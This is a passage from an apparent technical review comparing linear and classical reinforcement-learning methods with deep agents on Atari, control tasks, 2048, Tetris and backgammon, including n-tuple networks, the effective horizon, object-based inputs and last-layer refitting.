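The linear policies clearly beat DQN only on Boxing. They led on Atlantis by 2,939 points, but the winning strategy's scores had a standard deviation of about 9,100 across runs, so five more runs could easily reverse the order. On Space Invaders, CMA-ES almost exactly tied DQN, while the other two strategies averaged 1,640 and 1,488. DQN won the remaining six games, most of them by a wide margin.

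The scoring method probably inflates the linear policies' results. Each run's score is its highest measurement during training, and each measurement is an average of five test games, so lucky games can raise the score. If a policy's true average were 1,400 and its five-game averages had a standard deviation of 200, the best of 100 measurements would typically be about 1,900. DQN's 2015 scores also came from its best point in training, so they are somewhat inflated too, but nobody has measured whether the inflation is equal.

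Sticky actions were off, as they had been for DQN in 2015, so both agents could benefit from memorised moves. When Machado and colleagues re-ran DQN under stricter rules, its Space Invaders score fell by more than half. It is unknown how far the 768-weight policy's score would fall under the same rules. The 2015 DQN is also not a demanding baseline by current standards.

The Leiden study also compares the methods on equal inputs. Its researchers trained a small DQN network on the memory bytes, and evolution beat it on both Boxing and Space Invaders with fewer steps. This is better evidence for the linear policies than the tie with the published score, although the researchers acknowledge that DQN learns some games more easily from the screen. They also used a software library's default network design, which its developers had tested on control tasks, so a DQN tuned for memory input might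 have done better.

Evolution can score poorly even when it reads the game's memory. In *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026), an evolution strategy scored about 4 points on Breakout when training a simple network from memory, and 1.5 when training a convolutional network from the screen. DQN scored about 30 from the screen. Larger efforts have done better from the screen. The 2017 evolution strategy matched A3C, a deep agent from the previous year, on most Atari games, using 3 to 10 times as much data. Chrabąszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter followed it with a simpler strategy in *Back to Basics* (2018), which Wong and colleagues describe as comparable. But those agents were deep, so their scores are evidence for evolution as a training method, not for linear policies.

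### Easy benchmarks or needless networks?

Wong and colleagues suggest two explanations for their results. The benchmarks may be too easy to show what deep methods can do, or deep methods may be needlessly complicated. Both explanations predict ties on the present tasks, so more ties on similar tasks would not help to choose between them. Tasks that demand increasingly varied behaviour could help, because linear policies should fall behind on them if the present benchmarks are too easy, but keep up if deep methods are needlessly complicated.

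Rajeswaran and colleagues had already tried something like this in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017). The standard tasks start the body upright and end the episode when it falls, so a policy has to work only in a narrow range of situations. A NIPS reviewer of the paper remarked that a linear policy's success under these conditions may be unsurprising. In the paper's harder version of Walker2d, some episodes began with the body lying on the ground. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but it walked less efficiently than the neural network. A policy with 500 fixed features, each the sine of a random weighted sum of the inputs, did better than both.

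The harder task showed the limits of the plain linear policy, as expected under the first reading, but the agent still did not need to learn its features. With three runs per policy, the result is promising but not firm. A larger test would vary the starting positions, terrain and goals in stages, and train linear policies, policies with fixed random features, and networks at each stage.

On HalfCheetah, SAC scored 14,662 in the Leiden study, while the best linear policy that Mania and colleagues found in all their tuning scored 6,722. If much longer searches for linear policies also level off near 6,722, the network is doing something that a linear policy cannot. If they eventually reach SAC's score, the network's advantage is that it learns faster. That may be the case on Humanoid, where ARS once found a linear policy that scored 11,600.

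It would also help to test the type of policy separately from the method used to train it. The Leiden study trained linear policies with both evolution and gradients, but networks only with gradients. *EvoRL* (2025) supplies some of the missing results. On HalfCheetah, networks with two layers of 16 units scored higher than networks with two layers of 256 when trained with ARS or a basic evolution strategy. The extra units may be useless, or random search may work poorly with many weights. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), wider and deeper networks often generalised better on control tasks, which supports the second explanation.

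Random search can use data inefficiently even when a linear policy is optimal. Mania and colleagues tested ARS on the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem whose best policy is known to be linear. ARS found nearly optimal policies but needed orders of magnitude more data than a method that first estimated the system's equations and then solved them. *SMC-ES* (2026) describes ARS as competitive with standard deep agents but lists inefficient use of data as a weakness of evolution strategies in general.

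On Atari, we still lack results for a linear policy that takes the screen as input. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) is a step toward this. It compresses the input so that CMA-ES can search the weights of a small policy. The NIPS referee who remarked on the narrow range of situations also suggested a more general version, in which a linear policy receives the output of image filters trained on ordinary photographs. If that policy matched DQN on games such as Seaquest and Beam Rider, where the memory-reading policies lost badly, the result would be strong evidence that DQN did not need to learn its features from the game.

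## Why did lookup tables lead in the puzzle game 2048, and do they still?

The puzzle game 2048 is the strongest case for classical learning. Programs that add up entries from lookup tables still had the best scores among learning programs in 2023, long after deep agents had far outperformed classical ones on Atari. In December 2025 a small neural network overtook the table-based programs at building the largest tiles, though its training included some help that theirs had not.

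The player slides all the tiles on a 4 × 4 board in one of four directions. When two equal tiles meet, they merge into one tile of twice the value, and the player scores the merged tile's value. The game then puts a new tile on a random empty square. This tile is a 2 90% of the time and a 4 otherwise. Building a 2048 tile counts as a win, but play continues until no move is possible. People win about 1% of games, according to the game's author. Strong programs nearly always win, so researchers also report how often a program builds a 32,768 tile.

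### Tables over six cells

A table with one entry for each board would be too large to store. If each of the 16 cells can be empty or hold one of 15 tiles, from 2 to 32,768, there are 16¹⁶ arrangements, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. An n-tuple network replaces this table with several smaller ones, each covering n cells. A table over six cells has 16⁶ = 16,777,216 entries and fits easily in a computer's memory.

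To value a board, the program reads the pattern in each group of cells, looks up the entry for that pattern and adds up the entries. *Temporal Difference Learning of N-Tuple Networks for the Game 2048* (Szubert and Jaśkowski, 2014) gives an example of a table that covers four cells in a line. When the cells hold nothing, a 2, an 8 and nothing, the entry is −2.01.

A typical network has four tables, each covering six cells, with 67,108,864 entries in total. Rotating or mirroring a board doesn't change its value, so the program applies each table in all eight orientations and adds up only 32 entries to value a board. *Mastering 2048 with Delayed Temporal Coherence Learning* (Jaśkowski, 2016) classes the method as a variant of tile coding, the overlapping grids that did well on small control tasks. The method is linear, since each entry is the weight of one feature ("these six cells hold exactly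 this pattern"). But within a table's six cells it can represent any combination, such as a 256 that is valuable beside a 512 and a hindrance elsewhere.

### Valuing the board before the random tile

In each turn, the player slides the tiles, with a predictable result, and then a new tile appears at random. The board after the slide but before the new tile is called the *afterstate*. A program that values afterstates needs only one valuation for each possible move, while a program that values the board after the random tile must consider up to 30 boards for each move, because the tile can be a 2 or a 4 and can appear on any of up to 15 empty squares.

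The program chooses the move with the highest sum of immediate reward and afterstate value. It then corrects its value for the previous afterstate, s′:

V(s′) ← V(s′) + α [r + V(s′ₙₑₓₜ) − V(s′)]

Here r is the reward for the new move and s′ₙₑₓₜ is the afterstate it produces. Rewards are not discounted, so V estimates how many points the program will score from a given afterstate to the end of the game.

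Suppose a program has four tables and, to keep the numbers small, looks only once in each. The entries for the current afterstate are 400, 300, 250 and 250, so it expects 1,200 more points. A random tile appears. Sliding left would merge two 64s for 128 points and leave an afterstate worth 1,152, which makes 1,280. Sliding up would score nothing and leave one worth 1,240, and the other two directions are worse. The program slides left, and the error in its earlier estimate is

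δ = 128 + 1,152 − 1,200 = 80

With a step size of 0.1, it raises the estimate by 8 points, a tenth of the error, by adding 2 to each of the four entries. They become 402, 302, 252 and 252, and the new estimate is 1,208. The other entries don't change.

Szubert and Jaśkowski tested how much the choice of value matters. They gave three learning rules the same kind of network, 17 small tables over four cells each, and trained each rule for 500,000 games, with 30 runs per setting:

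| What the program values | Average score | Games won | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action (Q-learning) | 20,505 | 50% | 52 minutes |
| The board after the random tile | 48,930 | 87% | 6.8 hours |
| The afterstate | 51,321 | 91% | 2.2 hours |

Q-learning was still improving when training stopped, so it might have narrowed the gap. It also needed a separate set of tables for each direction, so each set learned from fewer moves. Given this gap, a DQN that loses to an afterstate program at 2048 may be losing because it uses Q-learning and not because of its network. Afterstate programs also need the rules for how tiles slide and merge, whereas Q-learning can work without them.

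### From 100,000 points to 625,000

Szubert and Jaśkowski then trained a larger network, with two tables over six cells and two over four, for a million games. Their best program averaged 100,178 points and won 97.8% of a million test games. It chose each move by comparing the afterstates of the possible moves, without searching ahead, and played about 330,000 moves a second. A hand-written program that searched for a tenth of a second per move won 89% of its games.

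Later programs combined the tables with *expectimax* search, which looks several moves ahead. It takes the best option wherever the program chooses and the average wherever the game adds a tile. The tables then value the afterstates at the end of each line. These are the main results, with search depth counted in the program's own moves:

| Program | Search at play time | Average score | Games with a 32,768 tile |
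|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | none | 100,178 | 0% |
| 2016 | none | 324,710 | 19% |
| 2016 | 3 moves | 511,759 | 50% |
| 2016 | 1 second per move | 609,104 | 70% |
| 2023 | none | 412,785 | 30% |
| 2023 | 3 moves | 563,316 | 58% |
| 2023 | 6 moves | 625,377 | 72% |

Without search, Jaśkowski's 2016 program gained most from giving each table entry its own step size. The rule, called temporal coherence learning, scales the step size by the absolute value of the sum of an entry's past errors, divided by the sum of their absolute values. Errors of +10 and +10 give 20 ÷ 20 = 1, so the entry keeps learning at full speed. Errors of +10, −10 and +10 give 10 ÷ 30, so the entry, now hovering around the right value, learns at a third of that speed. This raised the score without search from about 141,000 to 250,000. A more elaborate method for adjusting step sizes reached only 171,000.

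He also gave the program 16 sets of tables, one for each stage of the game, since a pattern's value may change once a 16,384 tile is on the board. This initially slowed learning because each set started from nothing. The program did better when it copied each entry from the previous stage the first time it needed that entry.

Another technique, "carousel shaping", starts many practice games from late positions that the program has reached before. Few games get that far, so the program would otherwise get little practice at them. In the version with the most tables, carousel shaping lowered the score without search from about 319,000 to 311,000 but raised the score with a three-move search from 470,000 to 491,000. A program that looks ahead needs good values for positions it has not yet reached, so the best way to train the tables can depend on how much search the program will use.

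The main new idea in the 2023 program, from *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (Guei, 2023), is to encourage exploration through optimistic initialisation. Earlier researchers had found that making random moves during training badly harmed learning, and they concluded that the random tiles provided enough variety. Guei instead set the initial table entries so high that every board started with an estimated value of 320,000 points. Boards the program has not tried then look better than those it has, so it tries them until their values fall to a realistic level. In tests without search, a network of eight tables built a 32,768 tile in 22% of games when it started with optimistic values, and in none when it started from zero.

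The complete program depends much less on optimistic initialisation. When Guei removed it but kept everything else, the average score fell from 625,377 to 592,390, with a margin of error of about 40,000 on each figure. Removing search lowered the average to 412,785, so search contributed far more to the record than any single change to the learning.

The record is uncertain because the 2023 program beat the 2016 one by only about 16,000 points at their strongest settings, which is well within the margins of error. Without search, it led by 88,000 points, which is much too large a gap to be due to chance. It also used a fifth as many table entries (268 million compared with 1.34 billion), but trained for about 200 million games compared with roughly 4 million. That training took 66 hours on one processor, or about 840 games a second.

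### What the tables cannot learn

Jaśkowski thought that his tables did not generalise well and "rather learn by heart". If every tile on a board doubled in value, a person would play in much the same way, but the tables have different entries for the doubled patterns, and the program has to learn those separately.

Guei's program gets around this with a hand-written rule called tile-downgrading. If the board has a 32,768 tile and several smaller ones but no 256, the program halves every tile above 256, searches from the altered board and plays the move it finds on the real one. The altered board has the same layout but smaller tiles, which came up far more often in training. The rule raised the average score with a six-move search from about 587,000 to 625,000. As with Blob-PROST on Atari, a person noticed a regularity in the game and wrote it into the program.

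Speed makes up for much of this weakness. A program that needs only a few dozen table entries to value a board can play an enormous number of training games and then examine millions of positions for each move. The work is also easy to divide. Jaśkowski ran 24 games at once, all reading and changing the same tables with no locking. The tables had so many entries that two games almost never changed the same one at the same moment, and training ran 24 times faster.

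### Neural networks before 2025

The first attempts with deep networks did badly. In work published in 2016, Guei and colleagues trained networks modelled on DQN's, with small filters and a separate input image for each tile value. Afterstate learning again did better than Q-learning, but only one test game passed 50,000 points, roughly the average score of Szubert and Jaśkowski's small tables. The networks had trained for at most 100,000 games, a fifth as many as the tables. Guei later attributed the low scores to an overly simple network and too little training.

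Kiminori Matsuzaki's results support that explanation. He kept afterstate learning but used a much more complex convolutional network. According to Guei, it averaged 406,927 points with a three-move search and built a 32,768 tile in 26% of games. It also beat n-tuple networks with the same number of weights. However, tables can have many more weights because they use so few at a time.

DeepMind's Stochastic MuZero, introduced in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022), had to learn the rules as well. The original MuZero predicts a single outcome for each move, so it cannot represent the random placement of new tiles, and it did much worse at 2048. Stochastic MuZero first predicts the afterstate, then the probabilities of the possible chance events. Its search follows the most promising moves and draws the chance events at random. It averaged about 510,000 points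 with around 100 simulated continuations per move, by Guei's reading of the results.

The abstract of *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* states that its agent, Stochastic MuZero, "matched or exceeded the state of the art" in games including 2048 and backgammon. Whether that holds for 2048 depends on how much time the classical program gets per move. A summary by Julian Schrittwieser, one of the researchers, describes the rivals only as agents given knowledge of the simulator. Stochastic MuZero's score of 510,000 is level with the published score of Jaśkowski's program using a three-move search, which takes less than a thousandth of a second per move. It is about 100,000 points below what the same program scored six years earlier with one second per move, so Stochastic MuZero did not exceed the best classical score.

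Stochastic MuZero came close to the tables while examining only about 100 positions, compared with an average of 4.4 million for a five-move expectimax search. Guei tried his tables with a tree search much like MuZero's, and they averaged 488,028 points with 140 simulations per move and 553,499 with 4,400. With a similar number of simulations, the neural network was at least as good as the tables, even though it also had to learn the rules. The tables were ahead because each lookup takes so little compute that a search using them can examine thousands of times as many positions.

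Training data gives a less consistent picture. Guei argues that a network learns more from each move than tables do, and that tables trained on 10 billion moves could not reach 240,000 points. But Jaśkowski's single-stage tables did reach it:

| Program | Training moves | Search at play time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuzaki's network | 0.7 billion | none | 228,100 |
| Jaśkowski's tables, single stage | 10 billion | none | 250,393 |
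| Jaśkowski's tables, single stage | 10 billion | 3 moves | 335,580 |
| Stochastic MuZero | 10 billion | about 100 simulations | about 250,000 |
| Guei's variant of Stochastic MuZero | 10 billion | 3 simulations | 359,721 |
| Stochastic MuZero | 100 billion | about 100 simulations | about 510,000 |

Matsuzaki's network is the best evidence for Guei's view, because it came within 10% of the tables with a fourteenth of the training. Stochastic MuZero is evidence against it, because even after 10 billion moves it needed search to match what the tables achieved without search. On Atari, the linear agent usually led early in training and DQN caught up later, whereas in 2048 some networks learned quickly and the tables overtook them by playing many more games.

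### The small network of December 2025

A developer trained the new network with PufferLib, a free software library that Suarez built for speed (*PufferLib 2.0*, 2025). The library's own games run at a million steps a second, so a network can now practise on a scale that once favoured tables. The 2048 network is recurrent, meaning it carries some information from one move to the next. It takes up 15 megabytes, while the 2023 tables take up about 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, some 70 times as much.

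The network built a 32,768 tile in 71% of its games and a 65,536 tile in 15%. The developer later raised the 65,536 figure to 34%. By the developer's account, the network does not search when it plays, so the fairest comparison is with tables that do not search either. Without search, Guei's tables built a 32,768 tile in 30% of games. With a six-move search, they did so in 72%, give or take 12 points, about the same as the network.

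The network's advantage is much larger for the 65,536 tile. With a three-move search, Guei's program built one in about 0.02% of games, the highest rate he knew of. It built none in a shorter test with a five-move search. Among games where his program built a 32,768 tile with a three-move search, about one in 2,900 went on to a 65,536 tile, compared with about one in five for the network, even before the later improvement.

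Neural networks have therefore taken the lead from lookup tables in play without search and in building the largest tile, but it is less clear that learned features are the reason. The network's developer started some practice games from hand-made positions with large tiles already in place, added extra rewards for good arrangements and ran 200 tuning sweeps to find good settings. A fair comparison would have to count that effort. Carousel shaping also lets lookup-table programs practice from late positions, but only from positions they have already reached, so a program that almost never builds a 65,536 tile still gets almost no practice playing with one. Guei's record program did not use carousel shaping.

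The missing experiment is to train Guei's tables on the same practice positions with the same extra rewards, adding some entries because the usual tables stop at the 32,768 tile. If programs using these tables reached a 65,536 tile about as often as the network, most of the recent progress would be due to the practice. If they fell well short, the network's ability to generalise would be the likely reason. In 2016 Jaśkowski had already suggested that faster learning might require learning a policy directly instead of a value function. A policy only has to rank the moves, so it can treat a board and its doubled version alike, while a value function has to give them different numbers.

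### Tetris and backgammon

Tetris supports his suggestion, although its best classical programs use weighted sums rather than lookup tables. The standard board has 200 cells, and Jaśkowski notes that n-tuple networks do not scale up to problems with so many dimensions. Tetris programs instead calculate about 20 features, such as column heights and the number of covered holes, for each place where the falling piece could land, and choose the place with the highest weighted sum. There are at most 34 such places on the standard board.

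Early programs learned the weights as a value function and cleared a few thousand lines per game. In 2006 István Szita and András Lőrincz instead used the cross-entropy method, a random search over weights similar to the evolution strategies tried on the control tasks. They added noise to keep the search from narrowing too soon, and the resulting program cleared roughly 350,000 lines per game. Its features were much the same as before, so the gain came from how it set the weights.

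Victor Gabillon, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Bruno Scherrer proposed in 2013 that good Tetris policies are easier to represent than accurate values. They tested a form of policy iteration that searches directly among policies, repeatedly evaluating the current one and training a better one. On the full-size board, it matched the cross-entropy method with about a sixth of the data. Both methods choose where each piece lands, whereas an agent that presses the buttons must also learn to steer it there, so scores from the two versions of the task are not comparable.

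In backgammon, neural networks have led since the early 1990s. The game has about as many positions as 2048, roughly 10²⁰ according to Boston College's *RL Final Project, Backgammon*. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used a small network that learned to value positions by temporal differences, from games against itself. According to Sutton and Barto's textbook, the first version had almost no built-in knowledge of backgammon, but after 300,000 games it was about as good as the best earlier programs. Later versions added expert features and a short search, and played nearly as well as the world's best players.

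In 1998 Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair trained a network similar to TD-Gammon's with a simpler method, hill climbing. They played the current network against a slightly altered copy and moved its weights towards the copy's when the copy won. The trained network won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a public test program by Tesauro that uses a weighted sum fitted to experts' preferences. Pollack and Blair argued that self-play and the nature of backgammon explained more of TD-Gammon's success than its learning rule did. Their network was still much weaker than TD-Gammon.

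Stochastic MuZero has since beaten the "Grandmaster" setting of GNU Backgammon, a free program that also uses neural networks. That setting searches three moves ahead and examines several million positions, far more than Stochastic MuZero does.

In 2048, Tetris and backgammon, the whole board is visible and consists of a modest number of discrete cells or points, so a program does not have to learn to interpret images. It can calculate the exact result of its own move before the next random event, and so can choose a move by comparing afterstates. Dice, new pieces or random tiles also lead it into varied positions even if it always plays the move it rates highest, although Guei's results show that this variety is not always enough. These conditions make learning easier for networks as well as for tables and weighted sums. Tables had a further advantage in 2048 because patterns of only six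 cells capture much of what makes a board good.

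## What makes a game easy for a simple method?

The number of states determines whether a plain table can work, but it predicts the other results poorly. A plain table failed on a simplified Breakout with a few million states, while lookup tables over groups of six cells led for years in 2048, which has about 10¹⁹ boards. Better predictors seem to be how far ahead an agent must look to find a good move and how much a person has done to pick out useful features before the agent receives its input.

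### Learning from random play

An agent can sometimes find the best move by comparing how well random play turns out after each one. In Freeway, random joystick movements are a little more likely to get the chicken across the road if it has just stepped forward than if it has just stepped back. A random player plays very badly, but its average results still rank the moves correctly.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested how often this works on BRIDGE, a collection they built of 155 short games without randomness. It contains 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of video games with computer-generated levels) and 33 gridworlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 decisions. For each game, a program visited every state an agent could reach, from a few dozen in the smallest games to tens of millions in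 the largest, and recorded every transition and reward. From these tables, the researchers could calculate the exact action values of random play and check whether always taking the highest-valued action is optimal.

It was optimal in 104 of the 155 games. The researchers also trained PPO for 5 million steps on each game:

| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Random play ranks the best action first | 80 games | 24 games |
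| Random play does not | 15 games | 36 games |

PPO therefore solved 77% of the games in the top row and 29% of those in the bottom row. Laidlaw and colleagues remark that on these games, modern deep agents seem to do little more than pick the action with the highest value when all later moves are random.

### The effective horizon

Random play can make a good move look worse than a bad one when the good move needs a precise follow-up. Suppose an agent starts with four actions, two of which are worthless. Of the other two, going left earns 0.2 points and ends the game, while going right leads to a room where one of four actions earns 0.6 points and the rest earn nothing. Random play earns 0.2 points after going left and an average of 0.6 ÷ 4 = 0.15 after going right, so an agent that trusts these averages goes left.

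A round of value iteration corrects the mistake. It replaces the average over the next actions with the maximum:

new Q(s, a) = expected reward + expected value of max Q(s′, b)

Going right is now worth 0.6, so the agent chooses it. Laidlaw and colleagues call the depth of this lookahead k. At k = 1 the agent acts greedily on the values of random play. At k = 2 it first applies one round of value iteration to those values, and each further increment of k adds another round.

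Depth is only part of the cost, because a learning agent has to estimate the values from a limited number of games. If two actions differ by 0.01 points, it takes a great many random games to find out which is better. The number grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the best action and the next best, in the state where that gap is smallest. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) combined both costs in one number, the effective horizon:

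H = k + log_A(1/Δ²)

Here A is the number of actions, and the formula assumes that the total reward for a game lies between 0 and 1. The gap depends on k, so H is the smallest value of the sum across all choices of k. For games of a given length, the amount of experience an agent needs is roughly proportional to A to the power H.

If a game has 4 actions, k = 1 and a gap (Δ) of 0.25, then 1/Δ² is 16, or 4². So H = 1 + 2 = 3, and 4³ is 64. Halving the gap to 0.125 raises H to 4, which quadruples the experience needed. In the left-or-right game, k is 2 and the gap is 0.4, so H = 2 + log₄(6.25), or about 3.3.

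A game can delay its rewards for a long time and still be easy by this measure. If each correct move earns a point, holding all the points until the end barely changes H, because games played with random moves reach the end and collect the points anyway. A game is hard when only one sequence of moves earns anything. With four actions to choose from at each of ten moves, random play succeeds in about one game in a million, and H is 10, the full length of the game.

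Real games can be much easier than their length suggests. A game with 50 decisions and three actions at each could take about 10²⁵ steps to solve in the worst case. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated an effective horizon of at most 10.2 for the first 50 decisions of Freeway, which has three actions, and PPO and DQN each solved this part of the game in fewer than 1.5 million steps.

The researchers then compared several predictors of how many steps each deep agent needed on the BRIDGE games it solved. These are rank correlations, so 1 would mean that the predictor puts the games in exactly the right order:

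| Predictor | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| States × actions × episode length | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Actions and episode length alone | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Steps needed by the other deep agent | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The effective horizon predicted PPO's training time slightly better than DQN's training time did. The size of the game, which matters a lot for methods that use a plain table, predicted little. But calculating the exact effective horizon requires the complete table of states, which nobody can compute for a full-length Atari game. The effective horizon also leaves out generalisation, so it doesn't reflect differences in how well agents transfer what they learn to similar states.

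### Two algorithms built on random play

GORP, short for Greedy Over Random Policy, turns the idea into a learning algorithm for games without randomness. It settles one move at a time:

1. Replay the moves chosen so far.
2. Try every possible sequence of the next k moves, finishing each game with random play. Do this m times per sequence and average the total rewards.
3. Add the first move of the best sequence to the list.

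With 4 actions, k = 1 and m = 50, each move takes 200 practice games. A game of 100 moves takes 20,000 practice games, or 2 million steps. Raising k to 3 increases the total to 32 million steps.

GORP stores only a list of moves, with no value table, features or network, yet it found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN on more than half of the BRIDGE games. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested it on full-length versions of the seven Atari games from the 2013 DQN paper, again without randomness. GORP beat both PPO and DQN on two of those games and one of the two algorithms on three others.

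A fixed list of moves becomes unreliable when a game no longer repeats exactly. In the follow-up study, Laidlaw and colleagues added sticky actions to all 155 games, and GORP solved only 26. Yet in more than half of the games, an agent that acted greedily on the exact values of random play (k = 1) still earned at least 95% of the best possible return, so sticky actions had not made good moves much harder to identify.

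SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning) is a version of GORP that copes with randomness by using regression instead of averages. To learn what to do at move i, the agent plays m games, following its learned policy for the earlier moves and acting at random from move i on. It fits a function that predicts the remaining reward from the state and action k − 1 moves after move i. It then works back to move i one move at a time, fitting a new function at each step to the reward plus the best predicted value at the following move. It then freezes its policy for move i and goes on to the next. When k is 1, there is no working back, and the agent learns each move by ordinary regression on the results of random play.

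Each agent had 5 million steps per game. Of the 155 sticky-action games, PPO solved 96, DQN 76 and SQIRL 69. SQIRL solved 85% of the games that both deep agents, PPO and DQN, solved, and none of the games that neither solved. On six full-length Atari games, SQIRL scored higher than both deep agents on three and lower than both on two.

SQIRL's designers tried five values of k on each game and searched for the smallest m that worked, whereas PPO and DQN received only light tuning. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding deep agents and do not claim that it is as practical as those agents.

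SQIRL also used deep neural networks for its regressions. Its results are good evidence that a simple *algorithm* can be enough, with purely random exploration and at most five steps of lookahead, but not that a linear agent can be. SQIRL's mathematical guarantees do extend to tables and linear functions, provided these can represent the values involved. Running SQIRL with linear regression on Blob-PROST features, starting with the Atari games where k is 1, would directly test whether a linear agent is enough.

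A short effective horizon makes a game easier for both simple and deep agents, so it isn't enough by itself to predict which will do better. But in games with a short effective horizon, a sophisticated learning rule is unlikely to decide the result, and the comparison depends mainly on which agent has the better features.

### Objects in place of pixels

One way to give an agent better features is to replace the screen with a list of the objects on it. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) introduced software that does this for more than 40 Atari games. It gives each object's type, position, size and colour. One version finds the objects on the screen by their colours. Another decodes them from the console's memory and runs about 50 times faster. In Pong, the list contains two paddles, a ball and the two scores.

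In one study, PPO learned from the positions of the moving objects in the last two frames, using an untuned network with only two layers of 64 units. After 20 million frames on eight games, with three runs per game, it played at least as well as PPO with a convolutional network that learned from pixels.

The object list did less well in a study with longer training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) list scores on 17 games for agents trained for 200 million frames. PPO with an object list beat PPO with pixels on four games (Bank Heist, Bowling, Frostbite and Pong), tied on Freeway and lost on the other 12. On Breakout, it scored 38 points and the pixel agent scored 391. Perhaps the object list mainly saves time early in training, as fixed features did for the linear agent against DQN. But the two studies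 also used different training software and different sets of games, so training length may not fully explain the difference.

An object list can also omit things that matter. OCAtari does not list fixed scenery such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, so the agent has to discover the walls by running into them.

Coordinates may not be the most useful way to describe objects, either. The network with an object list scored 733 on Asterix, 293 on Seaquest and 278 on Space Invaders, between about a sixth and just over a third of the linear agent's scores in the 60-game re-run. Blob-PROST records the offset between two objects directly, whereas a network that receives coordinates has to learn to compare them. The learning rules and test conditions also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it doesn't support the idea that any list of objects will make a game easy.

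### When the game changes after training

The 2025 study was mainly meant to find out what agents had really learned. Delfosse and colleagues created HackAtari, a set of more than 200 modified Atari games, by overwriting parts of the console's memory during play. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent normally follows the ball up and down. In the modified version, the opponent freezes whenever the ball heads towards the agent, which should not make the agent's task harder.

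The researchers recruited at least eight people for each of 15 games to check that the changes were harmless. The players practised on the original game, then played both versions. Their average scores were higher on the changed version in 13 games and lower in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

The agents had trained only on the original games. The table gives their scores before and after some of the changes. SCoBots are object-based agents that choose their actions with a decision tree.

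| Game and change | PPO, pixels | PPO, object list | SCoBots | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player in a new colour | 99 → −1 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball in a new colour | 391 → 4 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway, all cars stationary | 31 → 8 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong, opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
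| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 278 → 239 | 335 → 266 | 238 → 287 |

The Pong result suggests the pixel agent had been using the opponent's paddle to work out the height of the ball. In Kangaroo, a mother has to reach her joey, but agents tend to go after the enemies instead. Without enemies, the pixel agent scored nothing.

Object lists fully protected agents against new colours in Boxing and Breakout, but not against changes in how things moved. The score of the network with an object list collapsed in Pong just as the pixel agent's did, so it had probably learned the same shortcut. SCoBots were more robust and lost less than 30% of their score on 9 of the 15 games. IMPALA, which has a more complex network than DQN's, was the most robust of the ordinary deep agents. Its score rose slightly on Freeway with stationary cars, from 33 to 35, but it lost more than half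 its score on 10 of the 15 games.

SCoBots' scores had less room to fall because they started lower. On the 15 original games, SCoBots outscored pixel PPO only on Frostbite. On the modified versions, they were ahead on seven games and behind on six, and both scored zero on the other two. So which agent ranks higher depends on whether the test includes situations that were missing from training.

Delfosse and colleagues did not test a linear agent, and they trained all the object-based agents with PPO. Simple features are robust only to changes they were designed to ignore, so Blob-PROST would probably fail the colour tests, because it has separate features for every colour. An agent that had always seen a white boxer would not have learned the weights for a red one.

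### Refitting the last layer of DQN

Classical and deep agents usually differ in both their features and their learning rule, so it is hard to tell which one accounts for a difference in scores. In *Shallow Updates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Mankowitz and colleagues (2017) changed part of the learning rule and kept the network. The last layer of DQN is linear. It computes each action value as a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, so those outputs can serve as features for a classical method.

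Their agent, LS-DQN, trains like DQN but stops every 500,000 steps to refit its last layer by least squares. It passes up to a million stored transitions through the network to obtain their features, then solves for all the last-layer weights at once:

w = (M + λI)⁻¹ (b + λw₀)

M holds the average product of each pair of features, and b holds the average product of each feature with the target value. The current weights are w₀, I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ keeps the solution closer to w₀.

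With a single feature, the formula reduces to (b + λw₀) ÷ (M + λ). Ordinary least squares would give a weight of 2 both for a feature that is often active, with M = 9 and b = 18, and for one that is rarely active, with M = 0.04 and b = 0.08. If the current weight w₀ and λ are both 1, the formula gives 1.9 for the often active feature but only 1.04 for the rarely active one. If the feature is never active, M and b are both 0, so ordinary least squares has no unique answer, and the formula leaves the weight at 1.

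This caution proved necessary. After DQN had trained on Breakout, 96% of the features were zero, and refitting without any pull towards the old weights gave poor scores. With it, LS-DQN reached higher scores than DQN on all five games the researchers tried. They applied the same refit to Double DQN:

| Game | DQN | DQN with refit | Double DQN | Double DQN with refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 401 | 439 | 375 | 398 |
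| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 3,361 | 3,155 | 4,401 |
| Asterix | 6,012 | 13,637 | 15,150 | 16,270 |
| Q\*bert | 10,596 | 12,981 | 14,875 | 12,728 |
| Bowling | 42 | 75 | 71 | 81 |

The scores without a refit come from an earlier paper by other researchers, so software or chance may explain some of the differences.

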